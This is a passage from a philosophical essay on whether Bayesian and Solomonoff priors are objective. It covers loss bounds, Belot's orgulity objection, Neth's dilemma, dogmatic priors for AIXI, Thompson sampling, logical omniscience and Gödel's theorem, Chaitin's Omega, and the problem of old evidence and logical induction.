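The left side is the learner's total loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of someone who believed ν from the start. If w is 2^(-20), the learner loses at most 20 bits more than that person on any record, however long. If ν predicts every outcome with certainty and is right, the learner gives the actual outcome a probability below 1/2 at most 19 times, because each such prediction adds more than one bit to her loss.

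In the example of the device that prints only 1s, the first learner's three hypotheses had a total weight of 11/16. "Always 1" had a weight of 1/8, or 2/11 of that total. Her losses on the first four bits are 0.65, 0.81, 0.42 and 0.26 bits, and they continue to shrink. Their sum never exceeds log₂(11/2), or about 2.46 bits, however long the device runs. The second learner gave "always 1" a weight of only 1/64, or 1/37 of his total, so his limit is about 5.21 bits. The difference between their priors therefore changes the limit on total loss by less than three bits.

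The same reasoning applies to universal machines. If an interpreter for machine A takes 200 bits on machine B, the total loss of a learner who uses B never exceeds that of a learner who uses A by more than 200 bits. This is compatible with Sterkenburg's sequences on which two Solomonoff learners never agree, because the bound is on the running total, and one learner can repeatedly gain an advantage at some predictions and lose it at the next ones.

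### No date for agreement

The bound limits how much a learner can lose but not when she loses it. Suppose she gives "1s forever" a weight of 2^(-20) and puts almost all the rest on "1s for a million bits, then 0s". Both hypotheses predict the first million 1s with certainty, so seeing them leaves the odds between the two unchanged. She gives the next 1 a probability of about one in a million, so when it arrives she loses at once almost all of the 20 bits the bound allows. If we replace the million with a billion, the bound is still 20 bits.

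Someone who started with the opposite weights would make the same predictions over the same million bits, but would disagree completely with the learner about what comes next. No evidence available before that point could bring them closer. The disagreement can also survive a failed prediction. The learner could have expected a change with probability 1/2 on each of twenty dates, centuries apart, and still have given "1s forever" a weight of 2^(-20). The bound guarantees that she can't keep expecting changes like this forever, but for any date we choose, some prior allows the disagreement to last beyond it.

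So the reply that priors wash out does not help the two learners who had to bet on the eleventh bit after ten zeros. Neth accepts, for the sake of argument, that long-run convergence gives Solomonoff's prior some desirable kind of objectivity. That seems fair, but such convergence does not settle what to believe today.

### Certain of one's own success

A more radical objection is that the convergence theorems are an embarrassment to Bayesians. Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that they commit Bayesians to a kind of arrogance ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). In one of his examples, somebody reveals a number between 0 and 1 in binary, one digit at a time. Anna wants to know whether the number is rational, meaning that its digits eventually follow a repeating pattern. No finite run of digits can settle this, but she wants her probability for "rational" to approach 1 if the number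 is rational and 0 if it isn't.

By her own probabilities, Anna is certain to succeed. Suppose she sells a ticket that pays £1 if the number is rational. A trader buys it whenever her price is 1/3 or less and sells it back to her when her price reaches 2/3. He makes at least 33p on each completed trade, and loses at most 33p if the price never recovers after his last purchase. By Anna's probabilities, nobody can expect to gain by trading at her prices, so the expected number of completed trades can't be more than one. She must therefore be certain that her price won't swing between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The same reasoning applied to every other pair of prices shows that she must expect her probability to settle down, and the full theorem adds that she must expect it to settle on the truth.

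Belot compares this certainty with how many sequences would make her fail. He measures how many with a notion from topology, which he explains with a game. In the version for binary sequences, two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a sequence. A property is typical if the second player can always ensure that the finished sequence has it. Suppose Anna is open-minded, meaning that whatever she has seen so far, some further run of digits would raise her probability for "rational" above 2/3 and another would lower it below 1/3. The second player can alternate between the two kinds of run, so Anna's probability will never settle. Failure is therefore typical for an open-minded agent, even though she must give it probability zero.

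In another of Belot's examples, a coin is biased two to one towards either heads or tails, and it may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Tosses carry no information about which of the three it is, so a Bayesian agent will readily admit that they may not lead her to the truth about the coin's type. But Belot objects that she is just as confident about the rational number as about estimating the bias of an ordinary coin, although the first problem is far harder.

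In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply that the topological conditions behind the criticism are self-defeating, because they require extreme prior beliefs about things like the long-run frequency of an outcome. In the game, for example, the second player can push the frequency of 1s above 0.9, then below 0.1, and so on forever, so a typical sequence has no long-run frequency. Few of us would want to expect that of a coin. They propose a different standard of modesty, which requires rival scientific opinions to respond to new facts in a way that resolves disputes, and they support it with a result of Blackwell and Dubins.

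In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart (2019) answer that this reply targets conditions stronger than any Belot endorsed, and that there is a more compelling version of his argument. Another reply to Belot is to give up countable additivity, the axiom that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The argument about the trader covers any fixed number of digits, but extending it to the endless sequence requires this axiom. A Bayesian who rejects the axiom, as de Finetti did, may doubt that she will converge, but she also loses the general theorem that was supposed to make her prior unimportant.

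The charge of arrogance seems somewhat overstated. Anna's certainty resembles her certainty that a fair coin won't land heads forever, and topological typicality is a poor guide to what she should expect. But Belot is right that the theorem isn't independent evidence that her prior is good. The same theorem makes the gambler who expects tails after heads equally certain that his probabilities will converge to the truth.

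### Neth's dilemma

When critics object that the prior depends on the choice of machine, Solomonoff's defenders point out that all universal priors converge. They answer the objection that nobody can compute the prior by pointing to computable approximations. Neth's dilemma is that defenders can't combine these replies, because the computable approximations need not converge.

The construction starts from Putnam's method for building a computable sequence D that defeats a given computable prior. The prior never gives the next bit of D a probability above 1/2, so its probability for the whole sequence shrinks to zero. A second computable prior likewise gives probability zero to its own sequence, D′. The first prior can still give D′ positive probability, and the second can do the same for D. If both do, each gives positive probability to a sequence to which the other gives zero, so the Blackwell-Dubins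 condition fails in both directions.

For example, the sequence 101010… defeats Anna's even spread, so she gives it probability zero. A second learner puts half his belief on "alternating 1, 0" and the other half on Anna's even spread. Anna gives the first ten bits of the sequence a probability of 1/2,772, so after seeing them he favours alternation by 2,772 to 1. He gives the next 1 a probability of 0.9998, while Anna still gives it 1/2. The same recipe produces a different sequence that defeats him, and Anna could add that one to her prior. Each learner would then give probability zero to a sequence that the other considers possible.

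Neth uses a theorem by the philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart to show that if the condition fails, the first person must give some positive probability to polarization, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. The second learner gave polarization a probability of 1/2. On the alternating sequence, he becomes almost certain that the pattern will continue forever, while Anna still gives that probability zero.

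The two approximations could differ even if they came from the same universal machine, because two programmers might cut the calculation short at different points. A defender might respond by accepting only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. But every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, so the accepted priors would all rule out the same sequence, and Solomonoff wanted a method that could find any computable pattern.

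The defender can also say that the approximations are only tools for calculating her real prior, which is uncomputable. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since such an agent seems able to represent and act on only a computable one. Whether a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior depends on what it takes to have a prior, which is hard to settle.

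The dilemma shows only that agreement isn't guaranteed. Two well-made approximations could share millions of hypotheses, and the loss bound holds for each shared hypothesis, so the approximations may agree on every pattern anyone is likely to encounter. But the guarantee was the reason for calling the prior objective. Neth notes that the argument doesn't threaten subjectivists. Savage had already written that some disagreement among honest people isn't due to mistakes or poor communication, and that this did not distress him.

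### When the prior decides what the agent sees

The discussion so far assumes that everyone observes the same sequence. But AIXI's observations depend on its actions, which depend on its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a prior can lead AIXI to indefinitely avoid the actions that would produce evidence against that prior.

Leike and Hutter begin with any computable policy, meaning a rule that selects an action after each possible history, such as "always do nothing". They then describe an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the reward drops to zero and stays there, which they call hell. They call a prior dogmatic if it gives this environment a very high weight.

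Suppose the dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of 1/200. Scaled to sum to 1, these weights become probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.01. While the agent follows the policy, both give the same probability to everything it observes, so these figures never change. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, departing from the policy is worth less than 0.01, because there is a 99 per cent chance that it leads to hell. The agent will therefore depart only if it expects to get less than 0.01 by following the policy.

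A dogmatic prior of this kind is still universal, so it gives every computable environment some weight. Programs written for an ordinary machine need only seven extra bits on a machine with this prior. The interpreter in the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the policy, so it can also be short if the policy is simple. Leike and Hutter say we should consider such machines unnatural, but they face the familiar problem that a test based on short interpreters needs a reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to lists of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

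A case with two levers shows the effect on agreement. Two agents each have a copy of the same machine and will pull a lever 100 times. Both know that the left lever pays 0.5 every time. The right lever either pays 1 every time or, at the first pull, stops all payments for good. In fact it pays 1. The agents differ only in their priors:

| | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that the right lever pays | 0.01 | 0.99 |
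| Expected total from always pulling left | 50 | 50 |
| Expected total from always pulling right | 1 | 99 |
| Choice | Left, every time | Right, every time |
| Probability that the right lever pays, after 100 pulls | 0.01 | 1 |
| Total received | 50 | 100 |

The agents would still disagree after a million pulls, because they never share the evidence that would make them agree. Their priors satisfy the Blackwell-Dubins condition for any fixed series of pulls, and the cautious agent would agree with the bold one at once if it saw the result of a single pull on the right lever. The loss bound doesn't help either, because it covers only what an agent observes. The cautious agent predicts all its observations perfectly, so its total loss is zero. Leike and Hutter make the same point about AIXI in general, that it learns the value of its own policy but not the value of actions it doesn't take.

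If the bold agent told the cautious one about the right lever, the cautious agent would treat the report as another observation. The report's effect would depend on the probability that the cautious agent's prior assigned to reports about one machine being true of another.

### Is AIXI still optimal?

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, even "always do nothing", is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't give it an objective advantage over other policies that would hold under any prior. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever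 to an agent that makes the first policy's choice and nothing to an agent that makes any other. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good in every environment.

The other claim for AIXI was that it collects the most reward on average over all computable environments. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed this average, weighted by a universal prior, as a measure of intelligence. But an AIXI that uses one universal prior can score close to zero when the average is weighted by another. For example, the second prior might put nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever and every other first action leads to permanent reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory. They show that AIXI can have no counterpart to the invariance theorem.

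An exception is an agent that considers only its next reward. The possibility of hell can't affect its choices, and AIXI with that horizon does succeed at predicting sequences. But an agent that plans ahead can get stuck pulling any lever that gives it some reward.

### Agents that explore

The natural remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, does this. The agent draws an environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if that environment were the true one. It continues for long enough to cover nearly all the future reward it cares about, then draws again. With this method, the cautious agent would have a 1 per cent chance on each draw of selecting the environment in which the right lever gives the reward. It would try that lever after about 100 draws on average and learn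 the truth at once. With a prior probability of 2^(-20) instead of 0.01, it would need about a million draws.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that if an agent uses Thompson sampling on any countable list of environments that includes the true one, the expected gap between the value of its policy and that of the best possible policy shrinks to zero. This standard of success doesn't depend on the prior, provided that the prior gives every environment on the list some weight. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes, and the way it discounts future rewards meets some mild conditions, its average reward catches up with that of an agent that knew the environment from the start.

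However, the proof gives no rate of convergence. It also allows the agent to make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become less and less likely, and Leike and colleagues give an example in which this happens. The agent can also lose a lot of reward while exploring. In one of their cases, with illustrative numbers, one lever gives a reward of 0.99, one of a hundred others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent that stays with the first lever gets a total of 1 less than it would from the best lever. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50.

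Good performance doesn't require agreement, either. Suppose the machine has a third lever that pays either 0 or 0.3. The left lever pays 0.5, so no agent that knew the truth would pull the third, and therefore a Thompson sampler never does. Two Thompson samplers with different priors could disagree forever about what it pays. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, would do better at reaching agreement, because it has periods in which it explores whatever it expects to learn most from. But Leike and Hutter point out that it must sometimes take actions that it knows are very likely to be dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward.

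If the right lever does stop all payments, a Thompson sampler that runs forever will eventually pull it, while the cautious agent never will. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the sampler still counts as optimal in the long run, because once every lever pays nothing, no choice is better than any other.

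## Does logical omniscience include all mathematical truth?

The probability axioms require a kind of logical omniscience, but it doesn't cover every objective mathematical truth. The third premise of the LessWrong argument is that an ideal learner is logically omniscient and so already knows all of these truths. If that were right, two learners with different priors couldn't disagree about mathematics, though they can disagree about a coin, an emerald or a lever. Solomonoff induction needs separate treatment, because a learner that only predicts bits has no beliefs about theorems.

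### Certainty from the axioms

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, states the axioms in a standard form. Every logical truth has probability 1. No probability is negative. If two propositions exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The axiom about logical truths makes Anna certain of all of them at once, and the other two extend the demand to consequences. Suppose p entails q. Then p and not-q can't both be true, so we can add their probabilities, and the sum can't exceed 1:

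$$P(p) + P(\neg q) \le 1, \quad\text{so}\quad P(p) \le 1 - P(\neg q) = P(q)$$

If p implies q, Anna must be at least as confident of q as she is of p, so if she is certain of p she must be certain of q. For example, the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma are statements about infinite sets that imply each other given the remaining axioms of set theory. Under this requirement, anyone certain of those remaining axioms had to give the two statements the same probability, even before anyone had proved them equivalent. Dogramaci finds it hard to believe that giving them different probabilities before then was irrational.

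Philosophers often explain the requirement with possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* starts with a person who divides her confidence among a list of possibilities, exactly one of which holds. Suppose Anna gives 0.5 to a world in which it rains tomorrow, 0.3 to one in which it snows and 0.2 to one in which it stays dry. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true, so "it will rain or snow" gets 0.8. "It will rain or it won't" is true in all three worlds, so it gets 1 whatever the weights are. The logician Jaakko Hintikka analysed knowledge in a similar way in 1962, holding that a person knows whatever is true in every world compatible with what she knows. If it is true in every world that there are infinitely many primes, Anna must give that statement probability 1 too.

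Schoolchildren can doubt that there are infinitely many primes. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker explained such doubts without giving up possible worlds. He took a proposition to be the set of worlds in which it is true. Mathematical truths hold in every world, so on his view they are all the same proposition, and the child is unsure what the sentence expresses. This explanation is less convincing for a mathematician who has spent ten years on a conjecture and understands every word of it.

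Another defence treats omniscience as an ideal that people can only approach. Dogramaci discusses an example by the philosopher David Christensen. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but fails to conclude that she is in danger. Cherry believes only the general claim, and she also fails to conclude that Kelly is in danger. Only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen infers that rationality requires us to believe the consequences of what we accept, though not every truth. He also infers that a person who never made Kelly's kind of mistake would be logically omniscient. Dogramaci replies that Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, but nobody ought to care about every consequence of her beliefs.

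Even if Christensen is right, his example supports only certainty about what follows from what one already accepts. If a mathematical truth doesn't follow from anything Anna accepts, she is in Cherry's position regarding that truth.

### What Gödel's theorem leaves open

Some mathematical truths don't follow from the axioms an agent is certain of. If Anna is logically omniscient and certain of the Peano axioms, a standard list of basic principles about the whole numbers, she must be certain of every theorem that follows from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel found a way to encode proofs as numbers, which turns claims about proofs into claims about arithmetic. He then constructed a sentence, G, that amounts to "no number encodes a proof of G". If the axioms proved G, some number would encode the proof, and the axioms would also prove that it does, which contradicts G. So if the axioms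 are consistent, G has no proof, and is therefore true. The axioms can't refute G either, if they are true of the ordinary whole numbers.

Coherence then allows any probability for G, because G is true in some mathematical structures that satisfy all the Peano axioms and false in others. Anna can put 0.3 of her belief on structures where G is true and 0.7 on structures where it is false, and Bea can do the reverse. Both are coherent and certain of every theorem. The structures where G is false contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra elements larger than all of these. One of the extra elements meets the formal definition of a number that encodes a proof of G, although no actual proof corresponds to it.

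Adding G to the axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the longer list has its own unprovable sentence. So does any consistent list of axioms that includes Peano's and that a computer program could write out.

So anyone who wants the ideal reasoner to be certain of every arithmetic truth must stipulate it. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir did this in 1982 by considering only worlds that contain the ordinary whole numbers and giving every arithmetic truth probability 1 (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*). Gaifman and Snir were interested in beliefs about empirical matters and wanted arithmetic as a background language for stating hypotheses.

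A condition that looks much weaker has the same effect:

$$P(\text{some number has property } F) = \lim_{n\to\infty} P(\text{one of } 0, 1, \ldots, n \text{ has property } F)$$

Logicians call this the Gaifman condition. Let F be the property of encoding a proof of G. For each particular number, the Peano axioms prove that it does not encode a proof of G. Anna must therefore give probability 0 to the claim that some number up to n encodes one, however large n is. The Gaifman condition then requires her to give probability 0 to the claim that some number encodes one, which makes her certain of G. Mercier and colleagues prove more generally that a reasoner who is certain of the Peano axioms and obeys the condition gives probability 1 to every arithmetic sentence that is true of the ordinary whole numbers, and 0 to every sentence that is false of them.

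In effect, the condition assumes that 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the numbers there are. Most of us believe this, but the Dutch book argument with finitely many bets doesn't establish it. De Finetti would have had another reason to object, because the condition closely resembles countable additivity, which he rejected.

Stipulating that the reasoner knows all of arithmetic also makes its probabilities harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictions, which are limit-computable. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues use this to show that no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities of a reasoner who is certain of all those truths. Those probabilities are therefore not limit-computable.

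Certainty of consequences is easier to achieve. Mercier and colleagues go through all the sentences of the language in some order, accepting each one unless it contradicts the axioms together with the sentences already accepted, in which case they accept its negation. A reasoner who is certain of everything on the resulting list is coherent, and her probabilities are limit-computable. But what she is certain of depends on the order. For example, she is certain of either G or "not G", whichever comes first. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) describes a more flexible procedure that assigns probabilities to one sentence after another. Neither procedure is an algorithm, because no program can always determine whether a sentence could be true.

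### A stronger logic and the continuum hypothesis

A defender of the premise could reply that these reasoners use too little logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* states the axiom about certainty for tautologies, which in the strict sense are statements like "it will rain or it won't". The argument about G relied on first-order logic, which can also generalise about individual numbers. Second-order logic can also generalise about all collections of numbers. The Peano axioms, when stated in second-order logic, describe the ordinary whole numbers and nothing else, so every arithmetic truth, including G, is a consequence of them.

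This saves the premise for arithmetic, but no system of rules can derive all the second-order consequences of those axioms. A reasoner who is certain of them all has more than a perfect ability to follow proofs, because we are now counting the facts about whole numbers as part of logic.

In set theory, it isn't even clear which facts there are to include. In 1878 Georg Cantor proposed the continuum hypothesis, the conjecture that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel and the mathematician Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither refute nor prove it. A contributor to the online discussion *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* points out that on the standard interpretation of second-order set theory, the hypothesis has a definite truth value that no proposed system of proof can establish.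 Gödel also thought that it was definitely true or false. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins argues instead that there are many universes of sets, that the hypothesis holds in some and fails in others, and that none of them is the real one.

A reasoner who is certain of every first-order consequence of the usual axioms still lacks a mathematical truth if Gödel was right, but lacks nothing if Hamkins is right that there is no single answer. The premise covers only "objective" truths, so we can't use it to decide which of them is right.

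Hamkins's view is harder to extend to simple questions about computer programs. A program either stops or runs forever, and it is hard to see how that could depend on a choice between universes.

### Three streams of mathematical bits

A Solomonoff learner gives probabilities only to strings of bits, so it gives none to G. We can still test it on mathematics by encoding mathematical facts as a string of bits x and measuring its total log loss, −log₂ M(x). *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) treats this loss as a measure of how complex x is. For comparison, someone who gives every bit a probability of 1/2 loses n bits on a string of length n.

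If the shortest program that prints the binary digits of π has 1,000 bits on the Solomonoff learner's machine, the loss bound limits the learner's total loss to 1,000 bits. Someone who always gives the next digit a probability of 1/2 loses a million bits on the first million digits. A logically omniscient Bayesian is certain of the trillionth digit of π before seeing any of them. The Solomonoff learner doesn't know in advance that the stream will be π, so it has to see enough of the earlier digits to recognize the pattern, and even then it only comes close to certainty.

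The next stream records which programs halt. With all programs numbered in order of length, the nth bit is 1 if program n eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can print this stream. The stream contains a great deal of mathematics. For example, one bit is for a program that searches for a proof of G, and that bit is 0 exactly if G is true.

The learner nevertheless loses very little, for a reason that Janis Barzdin published in 1968. Suppose someone told us how many of the first million programs halt. We could run all million side by side until that many had halted, and then we would know that the rest never will. The count is between zero and a million, so it takes only about 20 bits to write down (2^20 is 1,048,576), but it determines a million entries.

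The learner isn't told how many programs halt, but its hypotheses include a program for every possible count. Suppose the first of four programs halts after 3 steps, the second never halts, the third halts after 50 steps and the fourth halts after 9. The true list is 1011, where 1 means a program halts and 0 means it doesn't.

| Assumed count | Programs that halt before the wait ends | List printed |
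|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0000 |
| 1 | First | 1000 |
| 2 | First and fourth | 1001 |
| 3 | First, third and fourth | 1011 |
| 4 | The wait never ends | Nothing |

A count that is too low produces a wrong 0, which the record will refute, while one that is too high produces no output. If the five counts have equal weights, the true list has probability 1/5, and the total loss is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, instead of 4. With a million programs, the loss is about 20 bits, plus a few bits to specify the length of the list and a fixed amount for the instructions. Doubling the length of the list adds about one bit.

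So the loss grows roughly as log₂ n. According to *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, Barzdin also proved that this can't be improved in general, because for some lists of this kind, any program that correctly answers questions about the first n entries has at least log₂ n bits. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* gives a limit on the description's length of about log₂ n bits if the length of the list is known, and about 2 log₂ n if the description must convey that too.

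The counting method takes 50 steps in the example, but no computable formula gives an upper limit on how long it takes for the first n programs. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008) describes a list of the same kind that can be compressed to about log₂ n bits if there is no time limit. Under any computable time limit, its shortest description is at least a fixed fraction of n bits long. An approximation with a computable time limit therefore can't rely on the counting method.

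The third stream consists of the binary digits of Gregory Chaitin's number Omega. Omega is the probability that a universal machine whose programs mark their own end will halt when coin tosses supply its program. Each halting program of ℓ bits contributes 2^(-ℓ) to this probability.

Suppose Omega begins 0.101 in binary, which puts it between 5/8 and 3/4. We run all programs side by side and add each one's contribution when it halts, until the total passes 5/8. Any program of at most three bits that is still running will never halt, because it would add at least 1/8 and push the total above 3/4. Likewise, we can use the first n digits of Omega to find out which programs of up to n bits halt. If we list everything those programs print and choose the first string not on the list, only a program of more than n bits can print that string. But we obtained it from n digits of Omega and a fixed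 set of instructions. So no program much shorter than n bits can print those digits, or a program of n bits or fewer could print the string too.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* shows that a sequence with this property at every length is random in a strict sense, and that the loss on a random sequence stays within a constant of n. The learner's total loss on the first n digits of Omega is therefore at least n minus a constant. Apart from that constant, the learner does no better than someone who always says 1/2, even though Omega is a definite number once the machine is fixed.

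### Same information, different loss

The halting list and Omega contain the same information, although the learner might seem to know which programs halt without knowing Omega. The first 20 digits of Omega reveal which programs of up to 20 bits halt, and those programs make up roughly the first million entries of the list. The learner loses about 20 bits in both cases, apart from constants. That information fills 20 digits of Omega but is spread over a million entries of the halting list. *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* describes an uncomputable sequence that spreads its information even more thinly.

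A learner can therefore have a low loss on the halting list and still not know the entries that mathematicians care about. Another comment in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes the search through very small Turing machines, which are simple model computers. The great majority clearly halt or clearly run forever, but whether some of the others halt depends on notoriously hard problems. The few bits that a learner loses could all come from these hard cases.

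### What the premise can still support

In Bayesian epistemology, the premise holds only in the sense that a coherent reasoner is certain of whatever follows from her axioms. To make her certain of all arithmetic truths, we have to add a further condition, such as Gaifman's. For Solomonoff induction, we can say only that the total loss is bounded on every stream that a program could print. AIXI has the same limit on prediction because it uses the same kind of mixture. If it observed the digits of Omega, its total log loss on them would be about the same as on tosses of a fair coin.

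A subjectivist can accept even the stronger version of the premise. If a mathematical truth holds in every possible world, knowing it doesn't help Anna work out which world she is in. She can agree with everyone else about all of mathematics, and her beliefs about the weather, the coin and the emeralds will still depend on her own prior and observations. On this reading, mathematics is objective because it has no content about the world, much as Ramsey thought the laws of probability were only rules of consistency.

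An objectivist will ask why we should stipulate that Anna is certain of G and not of its negation. Either certainty would be coherent, so the only good reason is that G is true. Her ideal beliefs then depend on a fact that is the same for every reasoner. The universal prior depends on such facts too, because M(x) is a sum over the programs that print x, whether or not anyone could identify them. If the facts about what programs print varied from subject to subject, the prior would vary too, even with the machine fixed.

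There is a fact about G even if, as the subjectivist could reply, the only objective facts in mathematics are about what follows from what. This is because G is equivalent, given the Peano axioms, to the claim that G does not follow from them. When Anna gives G a probability of 0.3, she gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that G has a proof, and it has none. So a reasoner can be certain of every theorem and still be wrong about which statements are theorems.

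The objectivist has the better argument about arithmetic, at least against subjectivism about facts. Permissivists and defenders of first-person hypotheses can accept this argument without giving up their views. The LessWrong commenter may accept it too, because they described mathematical truth as objective from the start. But the argument doesn't extend to physics, because Anna can coherently give some weight to worlds with different laws of nature.

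## What changes when a reasoner has to discover mathematics

A logically omniscient reasoner already knows everything a theory implies, so it learns nothing by working this out. Scientists spend much of their time working out what theories imply, and what they find can change their opinion of a theory as much as an experiment can. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour used this difference to object to Bayesian accounts of science.

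### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Glymour's example was Mercury's orbit. The point of the orbit closest to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that it moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and later measurements put the difference at 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounts for the difference. Physicists counted this as some of the best evidence for the theory.

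Let T be general relativity and E the motion of Mercury's perihelion. By 1915 astronomers had been sure of E for decades. If Anna gives E probability 1, she must also give it probability 1 on the assumption that T is true, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E)} = \frac{1 \times P(T)}{1} = P(T)$$

If a reasoner is already certain of some evidence E, updating on E does not change the probability she gives to a theory T, however well T fits E. Making her slightly less certain hardly helps. If she gives E a probability of 0.999, learning E for sure can multiply the probability of T by at most 1/0.999, an increase of about 0.1 per cent.

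In 1915, Einstein discovered that his theory implies the 43 arcseconds. But this is a mathematical fact, so a logically omniscient Anna would have been certain of it all along.

A Solomonoff learner would not have this problem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) points out that a perfect Bayesian tracks the probability of every hypothesis at all times. The learner would have had a program for general relativity among its hypotheses from the start, and that program would have gained probability relative to its rivals as the observations came in during the nineteenth century. The problem affects only reasoners who have to invent their theories and then work out what those theories imply.

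### Garber's repair

In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed letting Anna be unsure what follows from what. He added a sentence to her language for each claim of the form "T implies E". He treated these sentences like "it will rain tomorrow", which the rules of probability do not settle. She must still respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and if she is certain of both T and "T implies E", she must be certain of E. Garber proved that a coherent person can meet these conditions and still give such sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

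Suppose that before the calculation Anna assigns a probability of 0.1 to general relativity and 0.25 to the claim that it implies the 43 arcseconds. She knows that the theory implies some definite figure, and that any figure other than 43 would contradict the observations. Her entire 0.1 therefore falls on cases where the theory implies 43. When Einstein shows that it does, her probability for the theory rises to 0.1 divided by 0.25, or 0.4. Her probability for E was 1 throughout.

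Garber's proof shows that such a rise is possible, but coherence doesn't guarantee it. Suppose Anna had assigned 0.08 of her 0.1 to cases in which the theory is true but has no consequences for Mercury, and only 0.02 to cases in which it is true and implies 43 arcseconds. If her total probability that the theory implies 43 arcseconds, whether or not it is true, were still 0.25, Einstein's calculation would lower her probability for the theory from 0.1 to 0.02/0.25 = 0.08. This reaction would be strange but coherent. So whether a successful calculation supports a theory depends on the prior, as it does with any other evidence.

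The main objection to Garber's account is that it credits the discovery of the implication with supporting general relativity, when the support comes from Mercury's motion itself and continues today. An astronomer who has known about the calculation for forty years is as certain of the implication as she is of the orbit, so the implication has become old evidence too. A student who learns about the theory and its success in the same lesson has no earlier probability for the calculation to raise. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with exposing flaws in Garber's arguments in 1990. Garber's account may still be right about how Einstein's own confidence changed in 1915.

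### Hacking's weaker coherence

Ian Hacking had already proposed a more general change in 1967, in the paper where he pointed out that Dutch book arguments about bets made at a single time don't justify any rule for updating. The usual axioms require Anna to be certain of whatever is logically true. Hacking required her to be certain only of what she knows to be true. If she knows that two claims can't both be true, her probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities, but if she hasn't noticed, it needn't be. When she proves something new, she must change her probabilities to fit, even though she has observed nothing.

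Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the need for this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the axioms require Anna to be as sure of the digit as she is of the sum. Suppose she gives the claim a probability of 0.1 and it is false. A bookmaker who has looked up the digit can sell her a £1 ticket that pays £10 if the digit is a 7, and she is bound to lose. As Eells noted, anyone who knows a logical fact that she doesn't can make a Dutch book against her in de Finetti's sense. By Hacking's standard, Anna has done nothing wrong, since she couldn't have foreseen the loss from what she knew.

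This seems more reasonable to ask of people, but it is very permissive. Until somebody works out the digit, Anna may assign a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 to its being a 7. If she hasn't noticed that a digit can have only one value, she may assign 0.9 to each of the ten possibilities. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals don't settle what to believe about an implication before anyone has proved it.

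Hacking's change also complicates Jaynes's requirement that people with the same information should have the same probabilities. Two people can now have the same prior and observations and still rationally disagree, because one has done a calculation the other hasn't. An objectivist who accepts this has to count theorems as information.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction is an attempt to say what a reasoner should believe about mathematics before it has proofs. Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed it and describe it in terms of a stock market.

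A program lists proven sentences day by day. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of the Peano axioms that has a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in the language, and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A reasoner that prices it at 50 cents gives it a probability of one half.

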